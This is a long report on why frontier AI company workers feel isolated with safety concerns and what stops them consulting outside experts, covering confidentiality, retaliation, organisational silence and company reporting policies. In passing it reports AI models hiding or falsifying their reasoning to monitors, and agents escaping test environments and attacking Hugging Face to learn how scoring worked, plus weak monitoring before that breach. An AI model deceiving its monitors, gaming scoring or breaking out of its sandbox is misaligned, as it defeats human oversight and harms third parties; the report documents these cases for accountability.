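# Why workers at frontier AI companies feel isolated with their concerns, and what stops them consulting outside experts

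## Frontier AI workers, their concerns and the people they might ask

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though which companies count is a matter of judgement. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, surveys staff at those five and at Microsoft AI. Workers at these companies train the models, test them for dangerous abilities, protect the computers they run on and write the safety reports that accompany each launch.

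Workers at frontier AI companies sometimes suspect that something at their company could harm the public. This report calls such an unconfirmed suspicion a concern. The worker often cannot tell whether it is correct or rests on a misunderstanding. The people who could help are often outside the company, and a worker who asks them can lose a job, company shares or legal protection. Workers in this position "often feel isolated", according to OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), the press release for an advice service. OAISIS had an interest in the problem being common, and its release gives no figures.

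### What insiders see first

AI companies have models internally before anyone outside can use them, and these can be well ahead of the public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. According to her sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to the humans who monitor them. Customers can't check such claims, and neither can academics who can study only the released product.

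Mills's anonymous sources are not a representative sample of the staff, and they disagreed with one another. Some think researchers can work out how to control these models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The article is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the models are. It is better evidence that the argument about their safety starts among people who can see the models when almost nobody else can.

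Regulators are not much better placed than customers if they depend on what the company gives them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how likely various harms are. They said the companies then had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and none to share any with civil society.

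Some of this information may also be a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article, argues for whistleblowing because intellectual property law often hides the crucial facts about an AI system. It adds that whistleblowers have proved especially useful in other settings where outsiders know much less than insiders, including corporate wrongdoing. The argument seems right for insiders who have already recognised that something is wrong, but a worker with a concern does not yet know whether anything is wrong.

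Workers who see something early may still not understand it. Companies compartmentalise information, limiting each worker's access to what their own task requires. The information a worker lacks might fully explain what they saw, or make it look much worse.

### An invented case

An engineer at a frontier AI company might learn that colleagues reran a safety test until the model passed, and that the safety report shows only the last run. She might not know whether this is normal practice, poor practice or deception.

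Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of passing any single run, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one pass in ten runs is then 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. A team that repeats the test until the model passes will very probably get a pass even if the model usually fails, and a reader who sees only the final run will think the model is much safer than it is.

There may also be an innocent explanation. The test software may have crashed the first nine times before the model received the questions, so that only the tenth run was valid. The team may have fixed the model after each failure and then tested the fixed version. Or the team may have carelessly failed to keep a record, without meaning to mislead anyone. These can all look alike to the engineer. To tell them apart, she needs to know why the team repeated the test, what the report claims about its method,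 and what competent people in the field consider acceptable. She might find out the first two herself, but she probably has to ask someone about the last.

### Consultation, disclosure and whistleblowing

Consultation means asking someone to help judge whether a concern is justified, without asking them to act on it. For example, an engineer consults when she asks a university statistician whether a test report should list failed runs.

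Disclosure means giving non-public information to someone the company has not authorised to have it. She discloses information when she sends the statistician the log of the runs.

Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. For example, a worker blows the whistle when she tells the company's board or a regulator that a report conceals failures.

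A worker can seek advice, disclose information or report a concern without doing the other two. A report to the board may involve no disclosure if the board's members are entitled to see the information. If the engineer shows the log to her sister, she has disclosed it without seeking advice or reporting anything to someone who could act.

A consultation can turn into a disclosure partway through the conversation. Suppose the statistician says the answer depends on why the team ran the test again, whether anyone changed the model in between, and what the report says about method. These are reasonable things to ask about, but an honest answer to any of them may contain something the company has not published. If the engineer answers, the company can treat her as someone who leaked its secrets, although she accused nobody and may well have been hoping to hear that all was in order. Whether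 she has made a disclosure depends on what she passed on and to whom, not on why she asked. If she refuses to answer, the statistician cannot give her a more definite opinion.

A worker could ask a threshold question, which is a general question about where acceptable practice ends, worded so that it doesn't identify her or her company. For example, she could ask, "How often may a developer repeat a safety test before the report has to mention it?" This protects her fairly well, but it can only get her a general rule, and her problem may depend on the details of her case.

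Whistleblower law offers limited help at this stage. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* criticizes ordinary protections for concentrating on illegal activity, when many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives an example close to the engineer's, in which a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may clearly be taking a risk without breaking any existing law. Whether the engineer is protected may therefore depend on exactly what she has found, which is what she wanted to ask about.

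### What asking can cost

The most obvious obstacle is the confidentiality agreement, a contract that forbids a worker to share the company's non-public information. The letter's signatories wrote that broad agreements of this kind let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism rests on public facts. If the engineer had left the company and signed one, she could breach it by calling the published safety report careless.

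Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, and it ranges from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal or a lawsuit. Dismissal is a real threat at OpenAI. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most staff there work at will (the employer can generally end the job without giving a reason) and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed. One anonymous insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, instead predicts "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This is one person's guess, but such treatment would be hard to prove.

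Fear of punishment can deter people from permitted speech even when no one is punished, which is known as a chilling effect. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* describes a letter in which the three researchers warned of such an effect. OpenAI dismissed them in autumn 2026 and said they had mishandled sensitive information. The signatures on the 2024 letter also suggest a chilling effect. Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at a frontier AI company, and four of those five withheld their names. Five people are too few to measure the effect, and the signatures don't include workers who kept silent altogether.

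### The possible listeners

The engineer would naturally start with colleagues and managers. They know the test, though they may also be the people who reran it. The engineer can often talk to them without disclosing anything, unless compartmentalisation prevents it.

Workers can also turn to internal channels, such as a compliance office, an anonymous hotline or a board committee. AIWI looked at six named whistleblowers in AI and the wider technology industry and found that they had tried internal channels first. These cases don't show how often the channels work, because a concern that a company settles quietly is unlikely to produce a named whistleblower. Even finding the right channel can feel risky. Another insider in *Call on AI Companies* did not know the company's procedures well and found it uncomfortable to ask about them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's channels run through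 its legal team, and a worker might reasonably wonder whether that team would put the company's interests first.

If the engineer hired her own lawyer, the lawyer would owe a duty to her and not to the company. If she asked for legal advice in confidence, legal privilege would generally prevent others from using her request or the lawyer's answer as evidence. This makes a lawyer one of the safer people to talk to. A lawyer can explain what her contract forbids, but is unlikely to know how often a competent team reruns a safety test.

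Regulators, by contrast, appeal because they may be able to act on a concern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists a designated government body and the company's board as possible recipients of workers' reports, which would be made through secure and perhaps anonymous channels. But these channels are for people with something to report, and the engineer does not know whether she has anything to report.

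An outside expert is the listener most likely to be able to answer her question. This might be an academic, a specialist at a testing organisation, or someone from an industry with a longer history of dangerous machinery. People with that industrial background may be scarce inside the companies. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's launches before he resigned in 2026, writes that as far as he knows he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his essay at length. Robinson is describing one company from memory, but if he is right, an OpenAI engineer who wanted to know how aviation treats a failed test would have had to ask someone outside. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI responded to his criticisms by saying it is widening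 its work with external evaluators.

Sometimes an outside expert works inside the company as an embedded evaluator, an assessor with contractual access to its systems and sometimes its staff. OpenAI tried a briefer version of this after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, work from its offices for six days with an employee of the research group Redwood Research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. An evaluator who stayed longer could be useful to the engineer, since the company would already have authorised at least some of what she needed to say.

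Friends are easier to reach than any of these experts, and those who work in AI may know the answer. But a confidentiality agreement makes no exception for friendship, and nothing like legal privilege covers the conversation.

The remaining option is journalists, who can find their own experts and publish what they learn. The possibility of publication is a reason both to approach them and to hesitate, since an engineer who only wants to know whether she is right may not want her concern made public.

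### Barriers and their purposes

Some of the barriers the engineer faces exist for good reason. A competitor could use the details of how a company trains its models, and a criminal could use a list of the safety tests that a model fails. Even *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which criticises corporate secrecy, accepts this up to a point. It asks that workers be free to speak about risks so long as companies can protect their trade secrets. It also agrees that workers should start with an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation, once such a process exists.

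A company can therefore be entitled to keep the log of test runs secret even when the engineer reasonably wonders what it means. Which barriers make it hard for her to get a competent second opinion, and which of them serve a legitimate purpose?

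## Why a concern is hard to judge alone

The engineer who found the log of failed runs could try to settle the matter herself before she risks asking anyone, but even an excellent engineer could get stuck on the two questions involved. The first is whether a pass on the tenth run is good evidence of how the model will behave. The second is normative, meaning it is about what people ought to accept: how much risk a company may take with a model like this, and how much it must tell the readers of its safety report.

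### Few experts and fewer rules

Very few people have worked closely with any one unreleased model. If a team devised its testing method last month, nobody outside has had time to criticise it, and the people who understand the method best may be the ones whose conduct a worker is questioning. When OAISIS launched its advice service, Third Opinion, in 2024, it listed among the obstacles that few people may be able to follow a given concern and that there is little precedent for what is acceptable.

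Test results don't settle much either. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. Gladstone argued that a safety test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot confirm that a model lacks one. It also warned that a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and that hiding a dangerous behaviour this way is easier than removing it. One innocent explanation for the engineer's log was that the team had fixed the model after each failure. If Gladstone is right, that explanation is less reassuring, because the team may only have trained the model to pass that particular test. She could check by testing the final version on new questions, if she had the access and the time.

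A worker in an older industry might be able to look up the legal limit, but a worker at an AI company has few laws to consult. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, wrote that no US law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. They also noted that a worker who falls back on securities law may be able to argue that a broken safety promise misled investors, but could not argue this about a company that had promised nothing, however dangerous its models were.

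So the engineer can't conclude that a practice is either acceptable or wrong just because no law forbids it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the risks behind the 2024 open letter "weren't illegal yet". By writing "yet", they assume that lawmakers will eventually agree with the signatories. That may well happen, but a worker with an unconfirmed suspicion can't assume it.

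Specialists also disagree about what deserves worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of about 3,700 researchers and found that most wrote about everyday uses of AI, while few were preoccupied by extinction. The most common concern, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. When a survey by the research group AI Impacts asked directly about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent harm, its 1,489 respondents gave an average probability of 18% and a median of 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, so the exact figures may not mean much, but the gap between the average and the median shows that some respondents gave far higher numbers than the typical one. Two competent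 people could therefore interpret the engineer's log the same way and still disagree about whether it matters.

A worker may also lack the evidence she needs, because companies often restrict what each team can see. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the July 2026 cybersecurity test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. A worker who had seen only ten of those messages might have taken them for harmless chatter about scoring or for the start of an attack, and she could not have worked out which by thinking longer about the same ten.

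Several people can also each see part of the same problem without knowing it. Wilson and colleagues say this happened at the aircraft maker Boeing, where each whistleblower had seen safety hazards but did not know about the others. They argue that Boeing could dismiss the whistleblowers one at a time more easily because none of them could give a full account of the company's failings. Wilson and colleagues were campaigning for a whistleblower law, and Boeing would presumably tell the story differently. But even when nobody acts in bad faith, five teams can each see a minor irregularity without realizing that all five are part of the same problem.

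### How a room full of doubters stays quiet

The engineer's colleagues may share her doubt without saying so. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken named this problem in *Organizational Silence* (2000), which describes workplaces where employees widely keep their views about problems to themselves because they have come to believe that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed this up by interviewing 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them in a bad light, for instance as a troublemaker. The sample is small, and "at least once" is a low bar for anyone who has had a job for long. The reason is still interesting, because a company can have a good rule against retaliation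 and still have staff who say nothing because they don't want to look difficult.

People may also stay quiet because other people's silence has changed their minds. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported it. If students in groups of three had acted independently at the same rate, at least one person would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups, but someone did so in only three groups out of eight. When the experimenters put a student with two actors who ignored the smoke, one student in ten reported it. Most of those who kept quiet said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire, and suggested it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

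Pluralistic ignorance occurs when each person doubts privately and takes the others' silence for agreement. Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland studied it in *Pluralistic Ignorance* (1987). They gave groups of students a deliberately incomprehensible article and said that anyone who had serious trouble with it could come and ask about it, but nobody came. The students tended to blame their own silence on embarrassment and to assume that the others had understood the article.

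A meeting to approve a safety report could go the same way. Suppose eight people attend and nobody asks why the report shows only one run. Each person, including the engineer, may take the others' silence as confidence in the report. These experiments don't show how often this happens at frontier AI companies. The students in the smoke study were strangers who shared a room for a few minutes, whereas colleagues can talk afterwards. Still, the effect is strong enough that the engineer should treat a quiet meeting as very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

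*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The headline presents this as a finding about safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so it would count someone who kept quiet when a manager exaggerated what a chatbot could do. "AI workers" is also a broader group than staff at frontier AI companies, and without the sample size and recruitment method, the 82% figure is weak evidence.

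Leaders can also easily mistake silence for a lack of concerns. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary businesses. In it, 90% of executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI, but 30% of employees feared retaliation and so did not think it safe to tell the company about harmful AI behaviour. The two figures are partly compatible, since the other 70% of employees did not say this.

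### Engineers who know and can't act

A concern may be easier to judge than this section implies. Studies of ordinary software engineers suggest that many know what is wrong but lack the power to change it.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had faced at work and interviewed 21 of them for *It's about power*. They recruited through Twitter, programming forums, a developer meetup and channels devoted to software ethics. They acknowledge that the study can't show how common such concerns are, because respondents chose to take part. Seventeen respondents wrote about military uses of their work and 14 about privacy. Money worries, immigration status and employers' incentives limited what respondents could do about their concerns.

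The size of a concern greatly affected how easily engineers could raise it. One engineer reported a possible error in software for construction cranes. There had been several prominent crane accidents, so the company took the report seriously and traced the problem to a data entry mistake. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself. He felt he could hardly raise this, since he would in effect be asking the founders to close the business.

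A more recent interview study of AI engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research reached a similar conclusion. The University of Manchester's own press release, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), describes the engineers as having "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They could readily name problems such as unfair automated decisions, as well as safeguards, but deadlines, box-ticking and rewards for speed kept them from putting those safeguards in place. The researchers still plan to test the findings in a larger survey.

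Other developers go along with work they may later dislike. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, analysed by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. Saying so in a survey has no consequences, and the share who would agree if a manager actually asked might be higher or lower.

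Frontier workers may still need advice, but these cases suggest that it won't be enough for everyone. Someone who objects to payday lending already knows what it is, and an expert won't trace it to a software fault. The engineer with the log is more like the engineer with the crane, who had seen something odd and needed somebody to find out what it was. The crane engineer got an answer because the company was willing to investigate.

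### The evidence on loneliness

Direct evidence that frontier workers feel alone comes mostly from one organisation, OAISIS, which talked with more than 50 people in the field over about a year before it launched Third Opinion. It concluded that the obstacles to checking a concern could leave a lasting information gap, and it listed frustration, loneliness and mental strain among the harms to the worker. OAISIS does not say how it found these people, how many worked at frontier AI companies or how many felt lonely. It was also promoting a free service for people with this problem.

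OAISIS later renamed itself AIWI, and its co-founder Karl Koch helped write both policy papers on whistleblower law mentioned above, so the same evidence is easy to count more than once. Wilson and colleagues quote three answers from an anonymous staff survey. *Call on AI Companies* also prints one of them, the prediction of "subtle, indirect consequences", as something an insider told the group, so a reader of both could mistake one worker for two.

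The other two answers are more relevant to the engineer's problem. One respondent hadn't known of any government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The other thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred something more structured. Wilson and colleagues don't give a sample size. They promised the full results within months.

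AIWI has since opened a larger survey, developed with Coventry University, on how staff at six companies evaluate concerns and what stops them from speaking up. The results could eventually supply the missing numbers. Every question is optional, including the one about who employs the respondent. To keep out impostors, AIWI relies on its recruitment routes, trivia that only an insider should know, and a search for inconsistent answers. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, a contradiction that a nervous worker might notice. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results by October 2026.

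The Gladstone report is older, from March 2024, and comes from a different group. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris, its chief executive, told Perrigo that the project had become "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers". He said many of those who confided in Gladstone believed they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. Gladstone was arguing for government action, and alarming testimony helped its argument. The report shows that some insiders wanted an outside listener badly enough to talk to strangers working for the State Department, but not that they had nobody to talk to at work.

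Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowing cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020, and recommended that any government programme for AI whistleblowers offer guidance to people still deciding whether to report a concern. All the cases involve people who eventually spoke up, so they leave out workers who gave up for lack of advice and those whom a good adviser talked out of a mistake.

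### A thousand signatures

News from autumn 2026 may seem to contradict the idea that AI workers are isolated. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It also describes researchers who openly challenge their executives and get results. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some of these researchers had criticised.

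The workers were also talking to one another. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, an employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, draws on accounts from a dozen employees, who described encrypted chats and private dinners across several companies. Some joked that they had lost count of their chats. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon, then released video interviews with twelve current and former employees. It found them through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented.

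This is good evidence against one kind of loneliness. Connor Leahy, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies for regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet in public because they feared seeming too alarmist. If so, Coxon did what somebody in the smoke-filled room needed to do and spoke up. The group chats suggest that many of his colleagues already knew they agreed with him, so they were probably never completely ignorant of each other's views.

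But the signatories share a general worry, such as "We are moving too fast", which they can state without revealing anything. If the engineer says "My team ran the test ten times and reported one", she reveals a fact about a particular company, and a chat with members from three rival companies is a bad place to do that. She could sign every letter and go to every dinner and still have nobody she could safely show the log to. By its own account, OpenAI made a similar distinction that autumn when it dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information.

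An engineer two years into her first job may also lack the protection that makes open dissent possible. She has much less freedom to object than the small group of elite researchers Curi describes, whom their employers can hardly replace and some of whom have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even if she could share the log in such a group, she might learn little from the replies. People who already think the company is reckless will tend to find the log alarming, while her manager's friends will tend to find it normal. She needs an opinion from somebody who will judge the log by its contents.

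### What an expert's answer is worth

Suppose a worker thinks there is a 20% chance that her concern is serious. She finds an expert who flags 80% of serious cases but also mistakenly flags 20% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented.

If 500 workers had concerns like the engineer's, 100 of the concerns would be serious and 400 harmless. The expert would flag 80 of the serious ones and 80 of the harmless ones, so if the expert flags her concern, the chance that it is serious rises from 20% to 50%. The expert would reassure the other 340 workers, 20 of whom have serious concerns, so if the expert reassures her, the chance falls to about 6%.

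An expert who is right four times out of five can agree with her and still leave her at even odds, because harmless concerns are so much more common in this example that wrongly confirming a small share of them produces as many false alarms as there are correct warnings. If the expert reassures her instead, the chance that her concern is serious falls to 6%. She might then reasonably let the matter drop, although 20 of the 500 workers would be wrong to do so.

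She could ask a second expert about a concern that the first has flagged. If the second is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently of the first, he will flag 64 of the 80 serious cases and 16 of the 80 harmless ones. A concern that both experts flag therefore has an 80% chance of being serious. If the second expert doesn't flag it, the chance falls back to 20%, where it was before she asked anyone.

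Now suppose that both experts trained at the same company and make exactly the same mistakes. The second will flag all 160 cases the first flagged, and the chance stays at 50% because she has heard the same opinion twice. Most real pairs of experts fall somewhere in between. If the second repeats the first one's judgment in half of the cases and judges independently in the rest, he flags 72 serious cases and 48 harmless ones, and two warnings raise the chance to 60%.

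Advisers who share a blind spot can wrongly reassure her or wrongly alarm her. Two engineers from companies where everyone reruns failed tests may both see nothing odd in the log, while two outside statisticians who don't know how often the test software crashes may both be alarmed by nine crashes. She would do better to ask one engineer and one statistician, even if she could find more distinguished people.

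The expert also needs to know enough about the concern to judge it. If confidentiality forces the worker to leave out important details, the same expert might catch only 60% of serious cases and wrongly flag 40% of harmless ones. A warning would then raise the worker's estimate that her concern is serious from 20% to about 27%, which would hardly justify risking her job.

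## Asking colleagues, managers and internal reporting channels

An outside expert's opinion is of little use when the engineer has to leave out important details. Inside the company she can usually describe the whole problem, because many of the people she might ask already have access to the log. They may also know things that no outsider could, such as whether the test software really crashed. But they all work for the company whose conduct she is asking about, and some of them influence her pay.

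### A colleague, then a manager

A colleague who uses the same test software might answer her question in five minutes. If he tells her that the software crashed nine times, she can look for the error messages herself. If he tells her that everyone reruns tests, she learns what is normal on her team, which may differ from what is acceptable. Of the people she could ask, he is probably the least likely to repeat her question, though he hasn't promised to keep it private.

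A worker who wants to discuss a concern with a colleague should be careful about where they talk. OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists the use of non-approved communication channels as an example of misconduct. Two workers who switch to a private messaging app to speak frankly about a failed test could therefore give the company grounds for a complaint against them.

A manager is more likely to know why the team repeated the test and what the safety report was supposed to claim, but he may also have ordered the reruns. Even if he didn't, he may not be able to keep the conversation private, because OpenAI expects managers to escalate issues promptly. That rule is sensible for a company that doesn't want warnings to go no further than one manager, but it means a worker who only wanted to ask a question loses control over who hears about it. She could first ask him what he would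 have to do with such a question, although he would then know that she had one.

Asking internally can fail even if nobody refuses to answer. The manager might never reply, or he might say that the team has confidence in the model, which doesn't explain what happened to the other nine runs. A narrow question, such as "Did the model receive the questions in runs one to nine?", makes an evasive answer easier to recognise. If the employee isn't invited to a meeting about the safety report, that could be an oversight, but it is harder to explain the third time it happens.

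OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is fair advice for someone who has seen the reasoning, but the engineer has seen only the log and can't tell whether the reasoning was sound.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

A safety or security team may have the expertise to judge the log and enough influence to delay a launch. But going to them takes the question outside her own team, and at OpenAI the security staff also investigate employees suspected of mishandling information. Safety and security teams may also lack the power to act on what they find, as OpenAI's troubles in 2026 suggest.

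According to a New York Times account, two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives cited this account in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 29 October 2026, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

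The Times published that account on 29 September, and DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints it. The reporters saw emails in which the two employees wrote that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The workers said the company added no security measures. Employees also told the paper that colleagues had raised similar worries for months, and that OpenAI dismissed those worries or acted on them too slowly.

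Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said it needed to improve its security practices faster. He did not address the emails in his reported comments. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had also not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter, and asked for answers by 13 November.

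OpenAI has admitted that some other early signs could have led it to respond sooner. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) describes the company's report on the breach, which dates the models' first access to the open internet to 26 May. An internal team noticed around then, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

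The emails are good evidence that a specific warning can reach people with the power to act and still change nothing. When the employees asked about monitoring, the executives replied about the schedule. OpenAI later replayed the breach with new monitoring systems and said the systems flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the employees were right to care about monitoring, though it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

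The case doesn't show how often such warnings are correct. The public knows about these emails because a breach followed, and executives may have received other warnings about problems that never happened. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, called for the company to replace its management. That is a lot to conclude from emails the public knows only through a newspaper, especially since the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

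According to the same article, an outside researcher, Patrick Wardle, reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through OpenAI's programme for such reports, but the report languished. He then contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, who responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Similarly, an engineer who knows somebody on the security team may get a faster answer than one who fills in a form.

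### Formal and anonymous channels

OpenAI treats breaches of the law or company policy as misconduct, including intentional violations of its AI safety policies. It aims to acknowledge a formal report of misconduct within two business days and normally to give an update within 30. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.

OpenAI counts a good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm as an "AI safety concern". Examples include gaps in launch processes and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The Compliance team consults specialists and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

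The engineer may not know which kind of report she has, because that can depend on whether her colleagues broke the rules on purpose, and that is part of what she wants to find out. OpenAI tells staff who are unsure whether something is misconduct to report it anyway, and it doesn't require proof. It considers a report to be in good faith if the worker reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.

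A safety report may still leave her question unanswered. Compliance might conclude that the reruns were a business decision the right people had already considered, and tell her the review was over. She would know that somebody had looked at the log, but perhaps not why they found it acceptable. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes the new deadlines for replies, but OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct. For safety concerns, it promises to say when the review has ended but gives no deadline.

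She can report anonymously through OpenAI's Integrity Line, and Compliance can send her questions without learning her name. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify her, but the facts she reports might. If six people knew about the ten runs and five of them had approved the report, the company could easily guess that the sixth had used the line.

Many workers do not use internal reporting channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former insiders, and found that a large share of them didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. The research also suggests that some workers suspect a report would be useless or even a trap. One former insider said that managers were automatically notified when a worker took training on the whistleblowing process. If so, a worker could attract attention just by learning how to report.

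### What the companies promise

The table compares OpenAI's policy with the companies' other published arrangements. The Anthropic row is based on AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The last three rows are based on material from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety: its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the scores in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), and xAI's answers to a survey it ran.

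| Company | Who may report | What counts | Who handles reports | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, interns, contractors and others providing services | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Compliance with specialists; several teams can investigate misconduct | Yes |
| Anthropic | Employees, board members and apparently some research partners | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Yes |
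| Google DeepMind | Employees and extended workforce, under Google's code | Concerns under Google's code of conduct | Google described its process to the institute | Yes |
| Meta | Employees | Concerns under its code of conduct | The code describes an investigation process | Yes |
| xAI | Current employees | Legal breaches, credible safety concerns, pressure to lower standards and misleading claims | Human resources, with management's approval | No |

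All five companies promise protection from retaliation. Anthropic's row covers only reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. Neither the institute's assessment nor AIWI's campaign table covers Microsoft.

These differences matter to a worker with a technical question. At xAI, a worker's report about the log would go to a human resources department that needs management's permission to investigate. xAI also told the institute that it had none of the listed arrangements for getting technical expertise. OpenAI said its investigators could act independently and consult the company's own AI experts in confidence.

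The institute scored the policies in November 2025, before OpenAI adopted its current policy and Anthropic published its own. Each item was marked out of 10. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. No company scored above 3 for how it investigates reports. OpenAI got zero for protecting staff who report that the company has deceived outsiders about risks or suppressed test results. The engineer suspects something close to this. OpenAI's 2026 definition of a safety concern is probably broad enough to include a misleading safety report, though its examples don't mention one.

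Small differences between these scores mean little. The institute gave xAI a score of 5 for anonymous two-way reporting, although xAI had told the institute that anonymous reporting was not available. AIWI's later review of seven companies, *AI labs’ internal channels*, also found that the channels vary widely in what they cover, how far they protect workers and how independently the companies review reports.

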